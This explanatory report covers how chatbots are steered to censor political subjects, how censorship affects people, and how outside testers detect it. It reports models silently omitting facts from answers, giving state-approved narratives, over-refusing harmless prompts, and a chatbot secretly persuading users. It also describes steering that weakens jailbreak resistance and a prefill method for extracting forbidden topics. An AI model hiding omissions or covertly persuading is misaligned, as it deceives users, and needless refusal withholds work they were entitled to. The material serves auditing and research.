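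The model openly refused 32% of the sensitive prompts, nearly always skipping its reasoning as well. On another 44%, it skipped the reasoning but still answered, often with something close to the Chinese government's position. Refusals were more common for controversial historical events and criticism of leaders, while answers without reasoning were more common for challenges to China's sovereignty. Both percentages would probably be lower for ordinary political questions, since some of the prompts came from a collection of those that another Chinese model had already refused.

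Whether the model reasons depends on a single token, so it is easy to measure. Cyberey and Evans derived a direction from the difference between the probabilities of the token that ends the reasoning and the token that begins it. Steering along this direction with a negative λ made the 7B model reason again. It could then list reasons why the Tiananmen crackdown is taboo, including government censorship.

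When asked about Taiwan, the unsteered model skipped its reasoning and defended the One-China principle. With steering at λ = −0.5, it reasoned and acknowledged that the question is complicated, and at −1.5 it described Taiwan as an independent nation. The last answer takes a side in a dispute, so strong steering against censorship can change a model's stance as well as make it disclose facts it had withheld.

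A positive λ made the model more likely to skip its reasoning. In principle, a censor could use this to make the model give an approved narrative more often, without any refusals. But the measurements cover only whether the model would skip its reasoning, not what it wrote afterwards, and the method could work only on subjects for which the model has already learned an approved narrative.

### Steering on political questions

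García-Ferrero and colleagues worked on a much larger model, Qwen3-Next with 80 billion parameters, and tried to change its political refusals without affecting anything else. They used the simpler formula

h' = h + αsv,

where s sets the scale for each layer and α plays the part of λ. They also tried removing the existing component first, but their automatic search for the best settings chose the version without removal every time. The search looked for settings that lifted enough refusals while changing the probability of ordinary answers as little as possible. The best ones added a small amount at each of 16 layers.

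With these settings, the refusal rate on 340 sensitive prompts about China fell from 92.35% to 23.82%. The rate counts deflections and approved-narrative answers as well as open refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider the censorship completely removed, because some of the prompts call for insurrection and a refusal rate of 30% to 40% would have been reasonable. The model still refused 99% of a set of harmful requests.

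The main side effect was on an engineering test, where the score fell from 76.88 to 67.70. Scores fell by about three points in philosophy and two in programming, and hardly changed in health and school mathematics. Why the drop was largest in engineering is unclear. The researchers ran only three subjects from the collection that includes the engineering test, so scores in its other subjects may fall similarly.

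This precision depended on the prompts and on the model. When the direction came only from questions about China, political refusals fell to 27–55%, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, to 81–91%. The best method avoided this second drop when the training prompts also included mathematics, programming, ordinary conversation and harmful requests. It worked less well on two 4-billion-parameter models, and in one of them refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 55%. The researchers suggest that a small model represents all refusals in much the same way, so removing one kind weakens the others.

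The researchers then reversed the sign of the steering to try to stop the 80B model from discussing politics in any country. Their test questions included whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen and whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Without steering, the model refused 25% of such questions. Steering raised this to nearly 50% with minimal effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in needless refusals. When they pushed for 100%, the model also refused most general prompts.

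The simpler formula probably explains why steering could be selective at some strengths. It adds the same amount to every activation, so it preserves the differences between them, whereas the formula with removal sets every activation's component along the steering direction to the same value. Political questions presumably started closer to refusal, so adding a small amount made the model refuse many of them before it refused other questions. Adding a larger amount made it refuse nearly everything.

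The direction came largely from sensitive questions about China, but it also affected questions about European politics. A censor who used it to suppress answers about Tiananmen would also lose answers about the NHS. García-Ferrero and colleagues think a carefully chosen training set could aim the steering at particular topics, and could make the model deflect or omit information instead of openly refusing, but they don't report testing either idea.

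### Deciding when to steer

A better solution is to steer only when the prompt is about the forbidden subject. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two directions for this. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, and the behaviour vector v represents refusal:

h' = h + f·αv, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise.

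Here proj_c h is the part of the activation along c, and sim is the cosine of the angle between that part and the whole activation. Suppose c = (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.9. The activation (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95, so the model refuses. The activation (1, 3) has a cosine of 0.32, so the formula does not change it.

The software checks the prompt once, while the model reads it. If the prompt meets the condition, the software adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage that each model refused.

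| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: conditional | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
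| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

The condition removed almost all the needless refusals, but also some of the intended ones. Five of the seven models kept needless refusals within the 5% that China's national standard allows, but none reached the 95% refusal rate it sets for forbidden questions.

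If one prompt in a thousand were about the forbidden subject, a system with the small Qwen model's refusal rates would refuse about 24 unrelated prompts for every one it was meant to refuse.

The test was also fairly easy, because requests for help with crimes have little in common with requests for a list of countries that use the euro. Lee and colleagues made it harder by rewriting ordinary prompts to involve hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice or planning a crime. They could make a model refuse or stop refusing one of these subjects at a time, or combine conditions into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the comparison made a model refuse everything except one category, such as health. Rules that added refusals and rules that removed them sometimes interfered with each other when combined.

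Confining a model to one category worked better when that category was very different from the rest, as with hate speech, than when it resembled many other kinds of text, as with legal opinions. A political censor usually has to make much finer distinctions. Questions about the 1989 crackdown share names, places and dates with permitted questions about modern Chinese history, and none of these experiments involved separating subjects that similar.

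A check on the prompt alone can miss a censored subject that first comes up in the answer. For example, a request for a timeline of Beijing in the twentieth century might not trigger a refusal, and the model could then mention the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown partway through its answer. A filter on answers could still catch that mention.

### Side effects

General ability tests can miss the damage that steering does. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve: unrelated abilities, closely related behaviour, and that same related behaviour when users try to get round it. They steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The models mostly kept their knowledge and mathematics scores, and mostly still refused plainly harmful requests.

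However, the models became easier to trick. Goyal and Daumé put jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's restrictions, in front of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's safety score on these prompts fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the steering method, even though the training examples included refusals of harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested only plain harmful requests, so their 99% figure doesn't rule out the same weakness in Qwen3-Next.

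Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for disguised harmful requests lay close to those for harmless ones. As they explain, a direction that separates plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones therefore can't reliably separate disguised ones. If political questions behave the same way, a censor who derives a condition vector from plainly worded questions about Tiananmen could miss disguised ones.

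Steering also affects behaviours not obviously related to the target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models, from concision to detecting harmful intent. They steered each behaviour they could and had another model score all the others. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, or 33% to 50% of them. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with less than 0.01 for a random direction. In the smallest model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

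Most of the variation caused by steering was between longer, more elaborate answers and shorter, plainer ones. A censor who steers all the time might therefore change the length and style of answers on every subject.

The angle between two directions is a poor guide to side effects, since similarity explained at most 23% of the links between behaviours. A direction nearly perpendicular to refusal could still affect refusals. Similarity is also the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, but the side effects can differ. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how steering at one layer affects later layers. For the largest predicted effects, their method correctly forecast whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78%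 of the time. These findings rest on an AI judge whose ranking matched that of human raters for only four of the fifteen behaviours checked, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any particular link.

### Whether plain instructions do as well

A company that runs a model could instead write "do not discuss this subject" in the system prompt. Instructions worked better than steering in most of the recent comparisons, though these tested getting a model to express something rather than withhold it.

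In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models show a personality, a sentiment or a style at three levels of detail. The broadest goal might be to show enthusiasm, and the narrowest to use the word "hooray". They combined ratings for hitting the target, following the user's request and writing fluently into one score from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, instructions scored about 3 at every level. The best steering method scored 2.94 at the broadest level but 1.72 at the narrowest, and the usual difference-of-means method fell from 2.76 to 0.07.

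Steering is well suited to making a model refuse because refusal is a broad behavior. An approved narrative often depends on particular phrases, which a company could specify far more easily in an instruction than by steering.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar divide across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering did slightly better than instructions for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, which requires factual knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and instructions 89.1. Steering was especially good at making the model invent things, so a censor who didn't care what replaced the facts could probably use it to produce many falsehoods. But steered answers were less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 against 78.6 or higher with instructions, although the steering average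 may include settings too strong for practical use.

Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap between steering a model and instructing it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that an instruction affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering applies the same push to every token. They trained a steering method to imitate this uneven effect, and it compared favourably with instructions on two of three benchmarks.

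Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including two versions of that method, on two Gemma-2 models and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, among other things. Some steering methods could make the models express a concept more strongly than an instruction did, but always with greater side effects overall. In languages other than English, steering usually still had the intended effect, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A Chinese company that derived its steering directions from English prompts could have the same problem with its Chinese users.

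For refusal, however, conditional steering beat prompting in most of the categories Lee and colleagues tested. Their prompt told the model to answer one category of prompt and refuse the rest. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had at most 32 billion parameters, so a current model might follow the instruction much better. A fair test would use both methods to forbid the same political subject in a current model, then count the forbidden answers and the needless refusals.

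A user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore the instructions in its system prompt or to repeat them word for word, and these benchmarks don't measure that weakness. A steering vector contains no text for the model to repeat, though a disguised question may still get past it.

### Steering compared with filters

The condition in conditional steering works much like a prompt filter, but it sorts prompts by the model's activations instead of their text. It should therefore handle paraphrases better than a keyword list, though the owner of a keyword list can see exactly why it blocked a prompt. None of these studies compares the two on the same subject, so it is not yet clear which makes fewer mistakes.

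Steering takes little computation, just one comparison per prompt and a small addition for each token, and it needs no second model. The model refuses from the start of its reply, so there is no answer to hold back or delete. A bigger drawback than the computation can be that steering makes the model less capable. If steering is applied only to prompts that meet a condition, this loss should be limited to those prompts. The operator needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through another company's API can add a filter or a system prompt but usually can't steer.

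Filters are quicker to update than steering. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and that most of that time goes to the search for the best layer and threshold. This is faster than retraining but slower than adding a keyword. An operator can also use the same keyword list with any model, but would have to repeat the steering search for each new one because the settings differ. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for one condition in Zephyr.

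Steering is harder to apply to new subjects. Lee and colleagues found that adding more example prompts soon stopped helping, probably because the condition vector can only use distinctions the model already represents. A model represents Tiananmen in detail, which gives the condition vector something to detect. If an official's name becomes sensitive overnight, the model may have no representation that separates it from other names. An operator who wanted to block both kinds of subject would have reason to use steering for long-standing taboos and keyword filters for newly sensitive subjects.

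## Whether censorship works better when people do not notice it

Steering can make a model refuse to discuss a subject, but users notice a refusal far more easily than an omission. Omission might therefore censor more effectively, and research on people who live with censorship partly supports this. Most of that research is about websites and social media in China, so applying it to chatbots requires extra assumptions.

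### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts argues that even censorship that is easy to evade can be very effective. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017) describes how the Chinese government uses fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they say, or threatening to. The government mostly uses it against journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction makes information harder to get without putting it out of reach. The Great Firewall is an example, because anyone can bypass it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad. Flooding buries unwelcome information under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that government workers post about 448 million distracting messages a year on Chinese social media while posing as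 ordinary users.

Friction makes information harder to reach. People who badly want it make the effort, and everyone else makes do with what is freely available. Surveys found that only 3–5% of urban residents used a VPN. Many of those who knew about VPNs but didn't use one said that they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few said they were afraid. VPN users were richer, younger, better educated and more interested in politics than other people, so their ability to get past the firewall is weak evidence of how well it works on everyone else.

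Friction can also go unnoticed. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding redirect people "without making it obvious that they are affected by censorship." In one survey, only half of urban internet users knew the firewall existed, and Roberts suspects that many people who run into it blame a technical fault.

People who recognize censorship often react badly. In surveys, many Chinese users whose posts were removed said they felt angry, not fearful. In Roberts's experiments, people who experienced censorship became less likely to support it. According to China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall*, Roberts also found that censoring users makes them more likely to keep posting about the same subject.

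These findings suggest that a censor should avoid being noticed, but they don't show how much more effective censorship is when it is hidden. The inconvenience of using a VPN could keep most people behind the firewall even if everyone knew the firewall existed.

### Who sees a deletion

Chinese social media companies delete posts fairly openly. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 websites and repeatedly checked a sample of about 127,000 for deletions. The censors removed about 13%, mostly within a day. In place of a deleted post, a site might show a notice that the page does not exist, "has been deleted, or is being investigated", sometimes with cartoon police officers named Jingjing and Chacha.

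The researchers then looked at sudden bursts of discussion. When a burst concerned an event that could bring people together, such as a protest, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policies and other news, the share was slightly lower than usual. The censors even deleted posts about a false rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation, which had set off panic buying but had nothing to do with the government.

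The earlier study could not count posts that websites held back before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomly varying whether each post supported or criticized the government and whether it was about a collective event. Writing about a collective event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticizing the government made no clear difference. The sites held 40% of the posts for review and never published 63% of those, but they usually told the author that a post was under review.

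Deletion notices on social media went mainly to the people whose posts were deleted. Other readers saw fewer posts on a subject and had little reason to wonder why, so even an openly announced deletion can go unnoticed by thousands of people. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so everyone who would have read the answer sees the refusal instead. Refusals therefore reveal censorship to a larger share of the people affected than deletion notices do.

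### When people notice a block

China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Roberts and the political scientist William Hobbs studied the effect using 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with locations in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% got around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China, which suggests that many of them had just learned how.

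A VPN opens every blocked site, not just the one its user wanted. On the day China blocked Instagram, the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600%, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including pages on the 1989 crackdown. Those counts include readers outside China, but the increase coincided with the Instagram block.

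Hobbs and Roberts distinguish this "gateway effect" from curiosity about forbidden things. Instagram itself became less popular after it was blocked. People got VPNs because the block had interrupted a habit and they had no good substitute. Roberts told APARC, in *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, that sudden, visible censorship is an "Achilles heel of friction".

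If a chatbot suddenly refused every question about Hong Kong, including questions about hotels and restaurants, its users might switch to another model to plan a holiday and then find that it also answers political questions. A chatbot that left out only the protests would not give them this reason to switch. Needless refusals could therefore undermine the censorship more than refusals on the forbidden subject, which fewer people ask about.

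There is also some evidence that noticing censorship makes people curious. When China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, students who noticed the block and had a way round it spent significantly more time reading the magazine. Chen and Yang (2018) mention this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* as evidence that open censorship can backfire. But China blocked the magazine because of its coverage of the country's leaders, and the students may just have wanted to read that coverage. When the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, broke the same month, some of the study's participants more than doubled their reading of *The New York Times* that week without any new block.

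### Free access that few students used

The students belonged to a larger experiment, which is the best test of whether people seek out censored news once it is easy to get. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship. They randomly gave 963 of the others a fast, free tool for 18 months. To encourage 650 of these students to read foreign news, Chen and Yang also sent them two months of newsletters about blocked websites, then two months of quizzes. Each quiz paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

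About 55% of the students who received only the tool activated it, while 86% of students who won a free video subscription activated the subscription within a week. The students who actively used the tool spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

Ignorance of censorship can't explain this, because fewer than 1% of the students said they were unaware of it. The newsletters also told students that Chinese and foreign media often report sensitive events differently, but reading hardly increased until the quizzes began. Students who had activated the tool then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on *The New York Times*. Many kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged students later paid to keep their access.

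Their reading made a considerable difference. At the end of the study, the encouraged students answered an average of 0.9 more questions correctly than the others did, out of seven about recent censored news. Their trust in the central government was 21.3% lower. The sample was unusual because these were elite students and about a quarter of the original participants dropped out, but dropout rates did not differ between the groups.

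Chen and Yang think students were initially uninterested mainly because they underestimated what they were missing. If so, people can know that censorship exists and still be affected by it, because they don't know which facts it has removed or why those facts would matter to them. Chen and Yang cite an experiment in which people formed mistaken beliefs because they overlooked what was missing from the information they saw. Hiding what has been removed may therefore matter more than hiding that censorship exists.

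### From websites to chatbots

Students who never opened a foreign newspaper had not looked for the censored news, but someone who asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 already wants to know. If the chatbot refuses, the user still wants to know and can tell which topic is being withheld. If it instead answers fluently about the square's architecture and history, the user may be satisfied and see no reason to look further.

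How much a censor gains from this depends on how many people would otherwise look elsewhere. Suppose a share e of users would find the answer elsewhere after a refusal. If the model omits the facts instead, a share n notices, and a share d of those who notice finds the answer elsewhere. The omission keeps more people from the information if

n × d < e.

Hiding the censorship keeps an additional share of users, e − nd, from the facts. Here e is the share who would look elsewhere and find the answer after a refusal, n is the share who would notice an omission, and d is the share of those who would then find the answer. The gain can't be larger than e, so if e is only 5%, hiding the censorship can keep at most another 5% of users from the facts. If e is 60%, n is 10% and d is 80%, then 60% of users get the facts after a refusal and only 8% do after an omission.

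These numbers are invented, but they suggest hiding matters most where alternatives are easy to reach. A user in Toronto who gets a refusal from DeepSeek can open another chatbot in seconds, but a user in Guangzhou may need a VPN to reach a foreign one. The low rate of VPN use suggests e is small in China, although it is probably higher among people who have just asked a sensitive question.

The formula leaves out what users come to believe. A user who gets an approved narrative instead of a refusal may think they know the answer. A censor who wants to change opinions therefore gains something by giving the narrative even to users who would never have looked elsewhere.

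The argument assumes that few users compare sources. Within China, comparing one approved service with another may not help, since the same rules apply to both. Abroad, one user who notices an omission can post a screenshot. If one user in 10,000 noticed it, a service with a million users would have 100 people who could report it. But news doesn't always spread far. When one student in Chen and Yang's study read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

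The argument also depends on the answer containing no obvious mistakes, such as the wrong battles that Frank's edited Qwen3 model named. Users could also notice the censorship if a model omits the crackdown in one answer and mentions it in the next.

Censorship can also be hidden without editing a model's internals. For example, users may mistake a filter's blank reply for a technical fault. Editing the internals doesn't always hide censorship either, since a model steered to refuse is just as conspicuous as a filter that prints a refusal. The advantage of editing is that the model can write a new answer to each question that leaves out the censored material, which a simple filter can't do.

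### Experiments with chatbot users

Researchers do not yet seem to have compared a chatbot that refuses political questions with one that quietly omits the answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) comes closest. It showed participants in the United States 18 answers, of which two or four were refusals. But the questions were on general subjects rather than polarizing ones, and the design could not show whether a refusal changed how people judged later answers. For example, a refusal about Tiananmen might make a user suspicious of the same chatbot's answers on Tibet.

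Two studies of persuasive chatbots suggest that noticing bias weakens its effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants debated an economic misconception with a chatbot for three rounds, and the chatbot was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation offered some protection. But a warning doesn't supply missing facts, so a wary user may distrust an answer without knowing what is wrong with it.

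Secret persuasion can have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. The study concludes that changing a chatbot's instructions may not be enough to make persuasion both effective and undetected, since more forceful persuasion would be easier to notice.

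A censor has an easier job than this chatbot, which had to find openings to raise the subject and then change people's minds. A censor can wait for the question and leave something out of the answer. The small effect is therefore better evidence that hidden propaganda works poorly than that hidden omission does. A direct test could randomly assign people to a chatbot that refuses to answer, one that leaves information out, or one that answers fully, then measure a few weeks later what they know and whether they looked elsewhere.

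### Why a censor might want to be seen

Visible censorship can work through fear. The cartoon police remind people that someone is watching, and a chatbot's refusal could do the same, especially if the company suspends users who keep asking forbidden questions. King and colleagues found that websites were unsure exactly what they had to censor, and suggest that this uncertainty may sometimes help the government, because people who don't know exactly what is forbidden avoid more than they have to. Users who see occasional unexplained refusals might likewise avoid a whole range of subjects.

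Intimidation probably works best on people with something to lose. Journalists and activists in China deal with censors regularly and know they can be punished. Intimidation seems to matter less for ordinary users, since there is evidence that censorship angers them and they rarely give fear as a reason for not using a VPN. That could change if people thought a chatbot was reporting their questions to the police.

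Some censors also need to show that they are censoring. China's national standard counts refusals, so a model that evaded every forbidden question might do worse on that test than one that openly declined. A company that blocks bomb recipes also has reason to refuse openly, because it wants the public to know about the restriction and gains nothing by misleading a curious student about chemistry.

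Hidden censorship can also deprive the state of useful complaints. King and colleagues argue that such complaints help China's leaders find and replace corrupt or incompetent local officials. Chatbots that refuse to help with criticism, as Chinese models often do, could keep people from writing some of them. Liu and colleagues describe such a model as copying the state's restrictions without the monitoring and responsiveness that made them selective. The company might still have logs of what people asked, but not the detailed complaints they would have published.

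When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user can complain and the company can correct the mistake. If it leaves out a harmless fact without saying so, the user and the company may never find out. An official who asks the model about unrest in a province could get the same incomplete answer as everyone else.

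## What tests from outside can detect

A user who gets an incomplete answer usually has only that answer to judge by, but a tester can collect thousands of answers, changing one thing at a time, and compare them, even without access to the weights. These comparisons can show that a service treats one subject differently from another, or that it has changed since last month, but they rarely show who arranged the difference or why.

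### Matched questions

To tell political restriction from general caution, a tester can ask about a similar event that the suspected censor has no reason to hide. Frank paired Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State, Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. The measure is the difference between two refusal rates:

gap = refusal rate on Chinese subjects − refusal rate on matched subjects

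Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions in the 32 pairs neutrally, so the wording alone doesn't force a model to refuse.

Real events never match perfectly. Far fewer people died at Kent State than in Beijing, and a cautious model might answer questions about the larger killing more carefully. Liu and colleagues got a closer match by changing only the names of the cities and the government, but that method works for invented situations and not for questions about history.

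Frank also wrote the questions at four levels, from neutral to provocative. A model that refuses even a neutral question about Tiananmen probably restricts the subject, while one that refuses only accusations may be avoiding inflammatory language. Frank reports the second pattern for Microsoft's Phi-4, but the evidence is weak because Phi-4 refused none of the English questions and the Chinese set contained only the two harsher levels. The test therefore couldn't show whether Phi-4 would also refuse milder questions in Chinese.

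Another approach keeps the subject and removes the political wording. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* used GPT-4o to extract the topics from each sensitive prompt and put them into a template that asks whether the tested model can answer questions about them. If the model still refuses, the subject itself probably triggered the refusal. A "yes" is much weaker evidence, since a model can agree to answer and then give the approved narrative.

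Asking the same question in several languages can show whether a model has information it withholds, as it did for Zhipu's GLM-Z1. But small differences in refusal rate between languages mean little. Four of Frank's models refused no questions in English and two or three of 16 in Chinese. If three refusals fell at random among 32 questions, 16 in each language, all three would be in Chinese about one time in nine. Microsoft's Phi-4 was among the four models, so a higher refusal rate in Chinese is not in itself a sign of Chinese censorship.

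### How many questions are enough

Frank's first screen used only eight pairs of questions and found large gaps in 14 models. With 32 pairs, most of these gaps disappeared. Some of the changes, in percentage points, were enormous:

| Model | Gap with 8 pairs | Gap with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324 version) | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu's Ernie | −50 | +74 |

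With eight pairs, a single changed answer moves the gap by 12.5 points. If both refusal rates are near 50%, which is the least favourable case, and the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error for n pairs is

1.96 × √(0.5 / n).

The margin of error is about 49 points either way with eight pairs and 25 with 32. A tester would need about 190 pairs to reduce it to 10. Kimi's remaining gap of 9 points could therefore easily be due to chance.

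The small sample, which Frank blames for the reversals, probably doesn't fully explain them. Kimi's gap of 88 points in eight pairs means seven more refusals about China than about the West, while its gap of 9 points in 32 pairs means only three more. If the first eight pairs were part of the larger set and Kimi answered them as before, it must have refused Western questions more often than Chinese ones in the other 24. It seems more likely that the service answered differently the second time, or that technical errors distorted one of the screens. Eight of the 46 models in the larger screen returned too many errors to use.

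A tester should repeat the same questions on different days and also ask about new topics, because even a thousand answers about Tiananmen don't show whether the model censors answers about Xinjiang.

### Why refusal counts are not enough

The newer Qwen models in Frank's study refused nothing and got the highest possible score for official talking points. Their gap would be zero if measured by refusals, so a test has to assess the content of the answers to detect this kind of censorship.

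Most studies have too many answers for people to read, so they use an AI judge. Frank's Gemini judge and a human rater often disagreed on a set of 96 answers. The human found evasion in the Party's favour in 16% of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 32% and Gemini in 45%. The human considered most of Gemini's extra cases partly factual, vague or accurate. The judges agreed almost perfectly about Tiananmen but often disagreed about the Uyghurs. Matched questions don't cancel this error, because a judge is unlikely to suspect Party influence in an answer about Kent State.

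People also find evasion hard to identify. Two raters classified 128 answers in Chinese, and Frank measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 1.0 for refusals, 0.79 for propaganda and only 0.40 for evasion. A study that relies on an AI judge should at least have people check a random sample of answers on each subject and report how often they disagree with the judge.

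Omissions are even harder to detect, because the answer may contain nothing wrong. The tester needs a list of facts the answer should include. Casademunt and colleagues made theirs by splitting answers from GPT-4.1-mini into individual facts. That model has similar capabilities to the Qwen models they were testing, whereas a much stronger model might have supplied details that the Qwen models had never learned.

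Suppose comparable models mention that soldiers shot civilians in 80% of their answers about Beijing in June 1989. If the tested model mentioned it equally often, each answer would lack the fact with probability 0.2. The probability that ten independent answers all lack it would be

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. That rules out chance even for a tester who checks thousands of facts. The result is much weaker for a fact that comparable models mention only 30% of the time. Ten answers would then all lack it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, and a tester who checked 100 such facts would expect to find about three missing by chance.

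The calculation shows only that the model mentions the fact less often than the others do, which may be because it writes shorter answers. The tester can check this by measuring whether the model also leaves out uncontroversial facts that comparable models mention as often as this one. The tester can also ask directly whether soldiers fired on civilians. A model that confirms the shootings when asked but never volunteers them has the information and leaves it out.

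The tester must also know which fact to look for. A reference model can supply a list of facts to check, but the list will lack any fact that the reference model also omits. If all the comparable models had learned the same restriction, the comparison would find nothing. Historians and archives of censored articles are safer sources, though slower to use.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

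A model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes supply the missing facts itself. Qiu and colleagues took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on each. They then counted how many of the words in the topic appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer:

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

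The score was zero for 72 topics (11.1%). The model reasoned about the topic and then wrote an answer that contained none of its words. Only 12 topics produced an error or a blank reply. Zero scores were more common for specific events than for general issues, and mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

None of the 20 comparison topics, which had nothing to do with China, scored zero. But 20 is too few to prove much, because even if the true rate of zeros were also 11.1%, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none. The score is also crude, since an answer about the architecture of Tiananmen Square could get full marks for repeating the name.

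Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have written without suppression. They gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated the reply as the expected answer. On specific events, V3 used "transparency" in 52 cases where R1's answer did not. On general issues, R1 used "innovation", a word common in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, more often than V3 in 49 cases and less often in 17.

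These differences may partly reflect the method. V3 received a page of reasoning instead of a question, which could easily change its style. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "dimension", "objective" and "core", which are not sensitive terms. V3 may also have its own restrictions, in which case the expected answer would lack some of the same facts.

The comparison is impossible when a service hides the reasoning or the model skips it. Skipped reasoning is a clue, but not a reliable one. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, half of them refusals. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but 40% of the responses with skipped reasoning were not refusals. Some of those followed the Party's position, and others were short answers to harmless questions.

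### Searching for unknown forbidden subjects

All the methods described so far need a list of subjects to test. Rager and colleagues built a crawler that compiles the list by questioning the model, much as a web crawler finds new pages by following links. It relies on prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The crawler begins with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and starts the reply with something like "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model tends to continue with a list.

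The crawler keeps the first ten items and discards any it has already found. A model pushed into listing forbidden topics may invent some, so the crawler has the model write six requests about each new item and submits them without the prefilled words. If the model refuses at least half, the item counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round. Afterwards, another model groups similar items.

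To see how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues tried it on Tulu 3, a small model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The crawler found 31 of them according to the paper's summary, but the table of results adds up to 30. Simply asking the model what it refuses to discuss revealed 28 and took fewer prompts, so the crawler offers little advantage on a model that describes its own rules fairly openly.

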